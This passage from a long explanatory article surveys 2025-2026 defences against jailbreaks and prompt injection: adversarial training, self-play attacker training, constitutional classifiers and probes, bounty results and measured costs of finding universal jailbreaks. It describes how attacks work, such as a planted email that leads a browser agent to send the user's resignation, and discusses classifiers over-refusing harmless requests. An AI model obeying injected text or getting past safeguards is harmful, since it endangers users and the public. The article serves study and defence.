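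The training didn't clearly make attacks more expensive to develop. A highly successful message against Gemini 2.0 Flash had cost less than $10. TAP found its best message for Gemini 2.5 in 2,160 queries, compared with 2,700 for email and 4,320 for the calendar on Gemini 2.0. But the best email message against Gemini 2.5 was much less effective than the best one against Gemini 2.0.

Shi and colleagues are more optimistic than most earlier researchers about how adversarial training affects users. They report no noticeable loss of general ability, and the model scored about as well as other leading models on LMArena, a public ranking based on people's preferences between answers. They don't compare it with an otherwise identical model without the training, so they could have missed a small loss.

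In the calendar test, a warning worked better than adversarial training and was much simpler. Placed after the retrieved text, it told the model not to reveal private information, and it cut TAP's success rate on Gemini 2.0 to 10.8%. On the adversarially trained Gemini 2.5, the rate was 94.6% without the warning and 6.2% with it, so nearly all of the protection came from the warning. The obvious drawback is that users sometimes want an assistant to pass on private information, and Shi and colleagues think the warning may fail in more complicated situations.

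They say that training won't be a complete solution. Nobody can list all possible attacks, and their tests used the same search methods as the training, so protection against other methods is unknown. They treat adversarial training as one necessary layer among several, meant to make attacks harder and more expensive.

### OpenAI trains an attacker for its browser agent

OpenAI had a similar problem with the agent in ChatGPT Atlas, its web browser. The agent can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf, so hostile text on any page or in any email might redirect it. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker that the company trained by reinforcement learning to find such text. Before settling on an attack, the attacker can send a draft to a simulator, which returns the full reasoning and actions the browser agent would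 produce in response. The attacker then revises the draft and tries again.

The attacker found ways to steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. In OpenAI's example, a planted email makes the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing the out-of-office reply the user had asked for. Some of its strategies had not appeared in OpenAI's tests with human attackers or in outside reports. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on the attacks that worked, released it to all Atlas users, and used the attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards.

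It is unclear how much this helped. The announcement doesn't give success rates from before or after the update, the computation used, or the effect on ordinary tasks. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*, a spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful injections. OpenAI writes that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to scams aimed at people. It aims to find attacks before outsiders do and to keep making them harder to carry out.

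Both programmes deal with prompt injection, and their results may not carry over exactly to jailbreaks. In some ways prompt injection should be easier to train against, because an agent reading a web page rarely has a good reason to follow instructions in it, whereas a chatbot has to follow most of its user's instructions and work out which to refuse.

### AI agents that write attack algorithms

Attackers can automate their work too. *Claudini* (2026) used AI agents, in most experiments Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, to improve attack programs. The agent had the code and results of more than 30 existing GCG-type methods. It wrote a new method, tested it under a fixed computing budget, looked at the result and repeated this about a hundred times.

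In one experiment the agent developed its methods on three small open models, where the goal was only to make the model produce a random string of tokens. The researchers then tested the best method on Meta SecAlign 70B, which the agent had never worked with, by trying to make it output one particular word instead of following the user's instruction. With 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations per attack, perhaps an hour or two on one data-centre GPU, the new method succeeded on all 50 test instructions. The best earlier method succeeded on 82%, even after automatic tuning of its settings.

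Another experiment targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that judges whether messages are harmful. The agent's best method got 80% of 40 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons past the model, compared with 47.5% for the best existing method. Both had 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per attack. During development, each of the hundred versions of the new method had a budget of 10¹⁵ operations, which adds up to a third of the computation for a single final attack. This total excludes the computation for running Claude, which might have saved a human researcher months of work.

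The same computing budget now produces more successful attacks, and expert labour limits attackers less. It is reasonable to guess that attacks will improve as agents become more capable, but *Claudini* compared only four recent agents and no older ones. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did about as well as Claude, while GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 did worse. The agents also depended heavily on earlier human work, mostly combining and tuning known methods, and they did far worse when they started with GCG alone.

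The attacks need the target's weights, so they directly threaten only open models. *Claudini* describes the gain as less than a step change in the strength of jailbreaks. An earlier attack that needed fewer resources had also broken Meta SecAlign. *Claudini* recommends that every new defence at least survive this kind of automated attack before anyone believes claims about its robustness.

### Training attacker and defender together

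Defenders can reply, as OpenAI does for Atlas, that every attack an automatic attacker finds is also a training example. A developer can see the model's weights and hidden reasoning, which outsiders can't, and usually has more computing power. A better AI model also makes a better internal attacker. The argument holds if the model learns something general from the examples, but the attacker keeps the advantage if the model learns only to block each attack in turn, as KataGo did with the ring trick.

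Several groups have tried to get more general learning by training attacker and defender at the same time. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, have one model play both sides. As attacker, it rewrites a harmful or harmless request. As defender, it answers. A separate judge rewards the attacker if the answer is harmful or if the defender refuses something harmless. In its simplest form, the game is

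$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(y_A,y_D)\big]$$

Here π_A and π_D are the attacker's and defender's strategies, *y*_A is the prompt, *y*_D the answer and *r* the judge's score, which is negative for unsafe answers and zero for a plain refusal. Liu and colleagues prove that if the game reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the defender answers every possible prompt safely. The defender can always refuse, so its average score at equilibrium can't be below zero. The attacker is already sending the prompts with the lowest average scores, so all other prompts must also average at least zero.

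The proof assumes that the attacker has found the worst possible prompts, which no practical training run can ensure. "Safe" also means safe according to the judge. The theorem is a reason to train both the attacker and the defender, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the resulting model.

Training the attacker and defender together kept the attacks varied. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a defender that never changed, 86% of its attacks eventually used one tactic. When both were trained together, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks.

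*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, mostly at Meta, 2025) used separate models for the attacker and defender, and also changed the attacker's goal. An attacker that wins whenever the defender loses can win by making the defender write gibberish, which teaches the defender little. The attacker in this paper instead has to make a harmful request look harmless, or a harmless one look harmful.

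Both groups then tested their defenders against attack programs not used in training. The table gives the attacks' success rates against Qwen2.5-7B before and after joint training. The judges and test sets differ between columns, so the rates can be meaningfully compared only within a column.

| Attack | Liu and colleagues | Paulus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 30.5% → 18.5% | 45.0% → 7.2% |
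| TAP | – | 48.8% → 10.0% |
| AutoDAN | 55.5% → 33.6% | – |
| GCG | – | 61.6% → 25.3% |
| X-Teaming (several messages) | 88.0% → 80.0% | – |

The gains carried over to unseen attacks, especially those that resemble the training attacks. PAIR and TAP work much like the training attackers, and their success rates fell the most against Paulus and colleagues' model. GCG's strings look quite different, and Paulus and colleagues deliberately left such attacks out of training. X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over a conversation rather than the single exchange used in the training game, still succeeded 62% to 80% of the time on the three model sizes that Liu and colleagues tested.

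Paulus and colleagues also tested the model that Liu and colleagues had released, perhaps in an earlier version. PAIR succeeded against it 37.2% of the time, down from 45.0% against the original Qwen model. This improvement is much smaller than the one Liu and colleagues measured, which is a good reason to wait for outside tests before trusting the larger gains too.

It's also uncertain how much it helps for the attacker to improve during training. In one comparison, Paulus and colleagues had the attacker keep rewriting requests without improving. The defender trained against it failed on 5.1% of stored jailbreaks from HarmBench, compared with 4.7% after full joint training and 31.6% before either. On another collection, WildJailbreak, the rates were 16.6%, 8.5% and 69.6%. Most of the gain on these fixed tests came from training on fresh rewrites, and a smaller part came from the attacker's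 learning.

Joint training is practical for small models. Liu and colleagues' version took 44% to 48% longer than training against stored attacks. Paulus and colleagues allowed up to 48 hours on 16 H200 GPUs. That is 768 GPU-hours, six times what R2D2 used, and on faster chips. The effect on refusals of harmless requests varied by model. When these requests were written to look like jailbreaks, Paulus and colleagues' Qwen model complied with 94.4% of them, down from 100%. Their Llama 3.1 8B fell from 98.8% to 69.9%, although it did slightly better than before on a different test of harmless requests.

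Research on prompt injection moved in the same direction in 2026. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) attributes the failure of earlier trained defences partly to their small number of handwritten templates. Its method rewards a simulated attacker for variety and has the defender check each action against the user's task. In *CoDeL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) retrain the defender in rounds while searching for injections that still get through, especially those the defender notices too late.

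Joint training has not yet been tested against the kind of attacker that broke the earlier defences in these studies. Paulus and colleagues ran PAIR, TAP and GCG with their default settings, and Nasr and colleagues regard general-purpose attacks on modest budgets as too weak to show that a defence works. The jointly trained models also had at most 14 billion weights. The lower attack success rates on these models suggest that casual attackers will have more trouble, but they are weaker evidence that a determined attacker will fail.

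## 2025 to 2026: trained classifiers placed around the model

A chat model trained against attacks has to refuse harmful requests, however they are disguised, and still answer everything else well. These two goals conflict. From 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI gave part of the first task to safety classifiers, which are separate models or probes that check a conversation and block it if it looks harmful. Redwood Research had tried something similar in 2022 with its filter for injuries in fan fiction.

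Anthropic's researchers turned to classifiers after trying to train the model itself. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the gains from training a model on successful attacks did not reliably carry over to new settings, for instance from ordinary text to code. A classifier has an easier task because it only has to judge whether a text is harmful, so strict training can't make it worse at conversation. The developer can also retrain it without changing the chat model and adjust its strictness by moving a threshold.

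Sharma and colleagues also narrowed the goal to stopping universal jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A person without scientific training who wanted to make such a weapon would need detailed answers to many questions, and couldn't tell whether the answers were right. A jailbreak that works only occasionally is much less useful to that person than one that works nearly every time.

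### From written rules to a trained classifier

The method starts with a constitution, a list in plain language of what the classifier should allow and block. For chemical weapons, the list allows explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. Anthropic then builds the classifiers in four steps:

1. A model without safety training writes requests that cover every category in the constitution, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
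2. Automatic rewriting multiplies these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, putting them in the style of known jailbreaks and combining several such changes.
3. A model that receives descriptions of known jailbreak techniques writes new attacks, including very long ones and ones spread over several messages.
4. Anthropic trains one classifier on requests and another on answers, and adds a large pool of harmless text so that they learn to leave ordinary conversations alone.

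The second and third steps make this a kind of adversarial training, though a looser one than Mądry and colleagues' formula describes. The attacks come mostly from descriptions of known techniques rather than from a new search for attacks on the current classifier. The team ran the outer loop itself, adapting the classifiers whenever it noticed a weakness during development.

The answer classifier has an extra difficulty. Chatbots display an answer as they write it, so the classifier has to decide after every token whether the whole answer will turn out to be harmful. If its score ever passes the threshold, the answer stops there, which means that only the highest score so far matters. Training on the highest score alone can be unstable, because only one token in each answer then provides anything to learn from. Sharma and colleagues therefore change gradually from one score to the other:

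$$p_T=(1-\omega)\,s_T+\omega\,\max_{t\le T}s_t$$

Here *s*ₜ is the classifier's score after *t* tokens, and *p*_T is the prediction that training compares with the correct label. The weight ω starts at 0, so every token counts at first, and reaches 1 after three-quarters of training.

### How the first version held up

Anthropic tested a prototype in a two-month bounty programme. About 183 active participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for up to $15,000 per report. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. When the standard was full detail, no report answered more than five, and the most successful participant answered six across all their reports. The best reports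 mostly exploited weaknesses in the automatic grading, for instance with very long answers, so these scores may overstate what the attackers got.

However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for any company to accept in a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a cheaper version with a longer list of allowed topics and aimed it at chemical weapons. They tested it on stored jailbreak attempts whose disguises did not appear in the training data. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports an attack success rate of 86% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% with the classifiers. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. That is about 19 extra refusals, too few to rule out chance, though the rise was more noticeable for questions about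 chemistry.

The two tests therefore covered different systems. People had attacked the strict one, while the usable one was tested on a fixed set of attacks, a method that had made many earlier defences look stronger than they were. Sharma and colleagues also used their jailbreak data to choose the thresholds, which may have improved the score slightly.

In a public challenge in February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get a model guarded by classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that Anthropic judged borderline. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, the other two used several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

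The challenge was harder on the defence than real use would be, because an automatic grader told entrants whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week when it could have patched them. However, 3,700 hours is a misleading estimate of the work needed to find a universal jailbreak, because it includes the time spent by everyone who failed, and the winning team had at most seven days.

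The programmer Simon Willison objected to the bounty's focus on universal jailbreaks, since a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. The challenge partly supports his objection, since all 339 people in Anthropic's count got past the first question, although it was a fairly mild one about safety precautions. Anthropic replies that a weapon takes many steps. If an attacker needs detailed answers at ten steps and has a 60% chance of getting each one, the chance of getting them all is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, assuming that the steps are independent and the attacker has no other help. An expert who is stuck on one step needs only one answer, so the classifiers do much more to stop beginners than to stop experts.

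### A cheap check before an expensive one

In May 2025, Anthropic moved its bounty programme to the classifiers on a new model, Claude Opus 4. Further testing of the first design showed that attackers could disguise or break up harmful material so that neither the request nor the answer looked harmful by itself. Glukhov and colleagues had predicted part of this in 2023, arguing that a filter that checks only the answer can't detect a code the user has set up.

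Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the separate request and answer classifiers with one that reads both together. They also measured how much the disguises used to get past classifiers reduce the model's accuracy. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% of questions right on a hard science test, but 32.3% under one disguise and 49% under another. A jailbreak can therefore succeed and still leave the attacker with a much less competent assistant, although a better disguise might reduce accuracy less.

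The new classifier cost 50% more than the old pair, so the next job was to make it cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues put a quick check in front of it and sent only suspicious exchanges on to the full check. If *c*₁ is the cost of the first check, *c*₂ the cost of the second and *f* the share of exchanges that go on to the second, the average cost per exchange is

$$c_1+f\,c_2$$

The table shows this calculation for an illustrative million exchanges, counting one full check as one unit. The shares of exchanges sent on come from Cunningham and colleagues.

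| Design | First check | Second check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full check on everything | – | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Model a third of the size first, then a full check on 10% | 333,000 | 100,000 | 433,000 |
| Probe first, then a full check on 5.5% | almost 0 | 55,000 | 55,000 |

In the middle design, the small model that runs the first check uses 77% of the compute, so sending fewer exchanges on to the second check would save little. A first check that needs almost no compute cuts the total by a factor of eight.

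A linear probe adds almost no computation because it reuses the thousands of internal numbers that the chat model already computes for each token as it writes. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for harmfulness. For one open model with 27 billion weights, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion weights.

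The probe is harder to train than this makes it sound, because each training label covers a whole exchange. A harmful answer may begin with several harmless sentences, and the probe shouldn't learn to treat those as harmful. Cunningham and colleagues average the score over 16 tokens and give each position in the text a weight in the loss:

$$w_t=\frac{e^{z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'}e^{z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

In this formula, *z*ₜ is the averaged score at position *t*, and τ, which they set to 1, controls how uneven the weights are. A position with a score of 3 gets about 20 times the weight of a position with a score of 0. A low score on a harmless opening therefore adds almost nothing to the probe's loss, even if the exchange later turns harmful, whereas a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange adds a lot.

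On about 7,000 stored exchanges from human attackers, the probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. The two together did better than either alone because they tended to make different mistakes. The final system averages their scores for every exchange that reaches the second check. The probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the classifier did, a good reason not to let it refuse anything without a second check.

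A second example, with invented error rates, shows how the mistakes combine. Suppose 100 of the million exchanges are harmful. The probe sends 99 of them to the full check, along with 55,000 harmless ones. The full check blocks 95% of the harmful exchanges it receives and 0.9% of the harmless ones, so the system blocks 94 harmful exchanges and about 500 harmless ones. Most of the probe's false alarms only add some computation, but the harmful exchange it misses never gets a second check. The system blocks only 0.05% of harmless exchanges, but about five in six blocks are mistakes because harmful exchanges are so rare.

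Anthropic ran further bounties on each design. In the next table, a high-risk jailbreak got the model to answer at least six of eight questions in half the detail an unguarded model gives, and a universal jailbreak got it to answer all eight.

| System | Running cost (first version = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, retuned | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 4 | 0.073% |
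| Request and answer read together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Small model first | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Probe first | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is the firmest result. Anthropic puts the final system's overhead at roughly 1% of the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. The earlier figure of 23.7% was for a different model, so it is fairer to compare the two systems directly, and the final one uses 3.5% of the computation that the first version did. Checking in two stages accounts for only part of this saving. Computation fell by a factor of 5.4 when Cunningham and colleagues introduced the small model, but a more efficient full classifier would have cut it by a factor of three without the small model.

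Refusals fell by only about a third compared with the retuned first version, although Anthropic describes the fall as an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Both intermediate designs had lower refusal rates than the final one.

The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. If the first two systems in the table were equally robust, a difference at least this large in favour of the newer one would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts, and a gap this large between them and the older system would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. These calculations are rough because they treat attempts as independent and the bounty rules changed over time.

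The people who found the four universal jailbreaks against the first version reported spending an average of 27 hours on each, which is modest for a technique that works on every question. Nobody found one against the final system in about 1,700 hours. No bounty participant found one against the design with the small model either, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

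### Comparable systems at OpenAI

OpenAI described a two-stage design in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent. The first stage checks only whether a conversation is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model compares the content with a list of biological threats to determine whether the user may see it. The first stage caught 96% of biology-related content. On deliberately difficult examples, the second stage caught 83.8% of the content it should have blocked, and 64.7% of the content it flagged was dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing, all of which OpenAI patched. The institute had access to the monitors' reasoning and policy text, which an ordinary attacker would lack.

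A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) described classifiers that read the internal signals of the two larger GPT-5.6 models. If the signals look dangerous, the system pauses the answer while another model checks it. On hard test examples, the whole system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology content and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity content. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, over 5,000 times as many as R2D2's training run in 2024. The cybersecurity safeguards on its largest model block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier ones did. OpenAI accepts that this also hinders legitimate users, who can retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

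Other developers may well have similar systems they haven't described. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) found that robustness still differs sharply between companies, and recommends that developers screen inputs, reasoning and outputs.

### Whether classifiers fulfil the promise

There is a good case that scale and adversarial training, when applied to classifiers, did what their supporters expected, at least in a narrow sense. Classifiers trained on attacks also recognised disguises that were absent from their training. Sharma and colleagues trained request and answer classifiers in five sizes and found that larger ones caught more attacks at the same rate of false alarms. Training on more data and more kinds of disguise also helped.

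The training loop also works in daily use. After Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. It also flagged more harmless coding requests, a common side effect of adversarial training. Better rules can reduce these false positives. Fable 5 had launched with a deliberately wide safety margin, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a rewritten constitution and retraining cut biology-related blocks by about 85%. Anthropic chose to keep blocking professional work in fields such as virology.

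But the original hope was mostly about the chat model, and the results there are much weaker. Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone stopped only 14% of the attempts in Anthropic's automated test. On a sample of prompts from the first bounty, ordinary safety training cut the success rate from about 16% to 14%, while the two classifiers cut it to 0.5%. GPT-5.6 without its outer safeguards was about as easy to jailbreak as GPT-5.5. The classifiers are also usually smaller than the models they guard. The second version improved by reading requests and answers together, using internal signals and checking twice, none of which requires a larger chat model. The probe is a partial exception, since it uses the large model's computations, and larger models might provide clearer signals.

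The other objection is that the classifiers have limited coverage. They detect help with weapons and cyberattacks, so if a user wants help with, say, financial fraud, the model's own training may be the only safeguard. They also protect only models that the developer runs itself, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the classifier.

On balance, the classifiers seem to show that adversarial training works for building a narrow detector, and jailbreaks take much more effort in the areas they cover. They give little evidence that a chat model becomes robust as it grows.

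OpenAI has since gone back to training the model itself. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's next model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the largest GPT-5.6 model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) attributes the gain to new robustness training and reports that it extends to longer tasks. Neither announcement explains the technique, and Astra is also a more capable model, so the figures don't show how much of the gain came from training. If the improvement holds up against outsiders who adapt their attacks to it, it will be better evidence than any classifier that scale and adversarial training can remedy jailbreaks.

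## 2025 to 2026: what it costs to jailbreak deployed models

Developers usually compare a new model's safeguards with those of their own earlier models. FAR.AI's launch post *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) notes that such a comparison can show that a model has improved, but not whether it is hard to break or how it ranks against competitors. Outside testers have since measured both, first in hours of expert time and then in dollars.

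### Hours of expert time

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studied more than 30 leading AI systems in its first two years, and attacked the safeguards of some of them in partnership with their developers. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that its testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they tried to break. The answers they got were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. A good enough jailbreak therefore doesn't have to make the model much less competent, whereas some of the disguises that Anthropic measured did.

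The best-known result compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed about 10 minutes to get answers about biological misuse from the first, using a jailbreak that was already public. Getting them from the second took over seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak. Davies described this fortyfold rise in his talk.

The ratio depends heavily on the ten minutes, which is roughly how long it takes to look up a known trick and check that it works. Nobody knows how long the expert would have needed to invent a new jailbreak for the first model, so part of the rise may come from blocking known tricks. Blocking them is still useful, because most people who want to misuse a model probably rely on published tricks. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. But once somebody publishes the new jailbreak, the next attacker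 may need only ten minutes again, until the developer blocks it.

AISI credits the progress to extra layers of protection, such as deliberative alignment and classifiers, and to developers' efforts to find and patch universal jailbreaks quickly. Progress has been uneven. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, while others resisted attack for many hours. Defenses against biological misuse are among the strongest. They may also be easier to build than most, because few people have an innocent reason to ask for such help and a strict filter affects fewer users. In other areas, AISI's testers often broke the same model much faster, and some models answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak.

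Open-weight models are the hardest to protect. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without classifiers and cheaply train away its refusals, and the developer can't patch copies that people have already downloaded. AISI sees some early promise in removing dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it, but considers it unclear how precisely this can work.

### The AI Security Leaderboard

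An expert's hours are expensive and hard to reproduce, because they depend on who the expert is. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI published a cheaper test that they could run in the same way on every model. They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums:

- 23 ways of presenting a harmful request;
- 21 additions that make the model more likely to comply, such as a role for it to play;
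- 17 ways of transforming the text or converting it to another medium;
- 6 follow-up messages.

These can form more than 100 million valid combinations. The researchers drew 1,000 at random and had one experienced attacker choose another 500. They tested them on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cybersecurity. To count as a universal jailbreak, a combination had to pass three tests within a domain:

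1. Succeed on at least half of 8 requests.
2. Succeed on at least half of 24 other requests.
3. Succeed on at least 75% of all 72 requests.

The first two tests save money by removing weak combinations early. The table shows how many combinations passed all three tests in at least one domain.

| Model | Of 1,000 random combinations | Of 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
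|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models, Grok and Gemini. About 6% of the random combinations worked on Grok, compared with 77% of the expert's. On Gemini, the figures were about 2% and 46%. The expert hadn't tailored the combinations to any particular model, so a determined attacker could probably do better.

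The differences between developers also held across generations. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, had no universal jailbreaks in this test either. Ten of the expert's combinations worked for biology on Grok 4.3, and none of the ten worked on Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains Grok 4.5 was as vulnerable as Grok 4.3 or more so. Timm and colleagues think that Anthropic's and OpenAI's results come from more than a year of work on layered safeguards.

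### How the dollar figures work

The average cost per universal jailbreak is the total spent on attacking a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Total spending was therefore about $3,650 on Grok ($58 × 63) and $5,000 on Gemini ($278 × 18). These totals are fairly similar, so most of the gap between $58 and $278 comes from the number of jailbreaks found.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, though, and an average over dozens can be misleading. Suppose ten successful combinations are all variations on a single idea. A random search has to hit on that idea before it finds any of the ten, whereas ten unrelated weaknesses would be much easier to stumble upon. The attacker also has to spend money on making sure that a jailbreak is reliable. Timm and colleagues therefore calculated a second figure, which is roughly

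$$\text{cost}\approx\text{price per attempt}\times\text{attempts per combination}\times\text{combinations tried}$$

The estimate is for an attacker who tries each random combination on 8 requests, tests the promising ones on about 100, and stops at the first that proves reliable. The number of combinations tried is corrected for near-duplicates.

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
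| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cybersecurity | $206 | $581 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

If the attacker skips the quick check on 8 requests, the costs rise to between $719 and $954 for the first four domains on Grok, and to between $1,900 and $6,200 on Gemini.

The order of the models stays the same whichever way the researchers calculate the cost, but the order of the domains changes. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives an average of $24 for cybersecurity on Grok, the model's weakest domain by that measure. By the second measure, cybersecurity costs $206, more than any of the other three domains where the search succeeded. Many of the cybersecurity jailbreaks may have been similar to one another. The ranking of models is therefore more reliable than any single dollar figure.

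The launch post also overstates the Grok result when it says that $58 was enough for an attack that got harmful information out of the model in every domain. The $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and the random search found none for biology.

These figures exclude the cost of building the toolkit and the risk that the developer notices the attacks and closes the account. FAR.AI describes them as a measure of how hard a jailbreak is to find, not as a market price. Even so, a few hundred dollars is a trivial obstacle for anyone seriously planning an attack with weapons. A person could find the building blocks of some successful jailbreaks online in about fifteen minutes.

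### When the search finds nothing

A search that finds nothing can still put a lower limit on the cost. Let *q* be the share of random combinations that are universal jailbreaks. The chance that 1,000 of them all fail is

$$(1-q)^{1000}\approx e^{-1000q}$$

The chance of the search finding no working combination drops to 5% when *q*, the share of combinations that work, is about 0.3%. So if more than one combination in 333 worked, the search would very probably have found one. An attacker using the same method should expect to try at least 333 combinations, which would cost about $14,200 at the researchers' prices.

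The lower limit applies to the expected cost, so a lucky attacker could pay less. If exactly 0.3% of combinations worked, someone who tried only 100 would still have a 26% chance of finding one. The figure for Claude Fable 5 is the same as for Grok's biological safeguards because it mainly reflects how many combinations the researchers tried. There is no upper limit, so the real cost could be $20,000, a million dollars, or infinite if no combination of these building blocks works.

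The zeros for biology on Grok and Gemini are especially uncertain because the automatic graders, when checked against human judgments, missed 33% of successful jailbreaks in biology and 24% overall. If they missed a third of every biology jailbreak's successes, a jailbreak that worked on all 72 requests would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The error rate surely varies between jailbreaks, since ten did pass on Grok 4.3, but the search may well have missed others.

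The counts of zero successful jailbreaks for Anthropic and OpenAI look more reliable than the counts for weaker models. The researchers read 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and concluded that none was a successful jailbreak. They didn't check whether the answers from the weaker models were scientifically correct, so some of the jailbreaks they counted may have been less useful than they looked.

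A bigger limitation is that Timm and colleagues fixed all the attacks in advance. They left out every method that adapts an attack to the target's behaviour, such as GCG, because running such searches on so many requests would have cost too much. They acknowledge that these methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke in 2025 had also looked nearly perfect against fixed attacks.

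Anthropic's bounty programmes have at least tested its classifiers against people who could adapt their attacks. There is already some evidence against reading too much into the zero for GPT-5.6 Sol. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, an AI Frontiers article co-written by one of the leaderboard's researchers, mentions a jailbreak that got this model to help with cyberattacks. FAR.AI itself calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

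### Rankings from late 2026

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. It includes one test for chemical weapons and one for biological weapons, each covering 54 models. The company draws its attacks from public competitions and keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. In November 2026, attempts to get help from Google's Gemini 4 Neon succeeded 5.7% of the time for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the rate for chemical weapons was 1.4%.

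If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 12 attempts on Gemini and about 50 on Astra. A person could make 50 attempts in an afternoon, and a program could make them much faster. But a success in this test needn't be a universal jailbreak, so these figures aren't comparable with FAR.AI's. Getting reliable answers to a whole series of questions would be much harder than the single-attempt rates suggest. The fourfold difference between the two models is still consistent with FAR.AI's July finding, from a different test on different models, that OpenAI's safeguards were stronger than Google's.

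Both of these measures use only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get the best score. The index described in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines four public tests with a new one that applies common jailbreak techniques, and it gives credit for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones. This matters especially for a model like Claude Fable 5, whose resistance comes partly from classifiers that block many harmless requests by design.

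### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A single jailbreak led to the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 three days after its launch. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026 alongside Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards. Anthropic considers that model better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Only a small number of trusted partners received Mythos 5, for defensive work, so the safeguards on Fable 5 were the main thing keeping those abilities from the general public.

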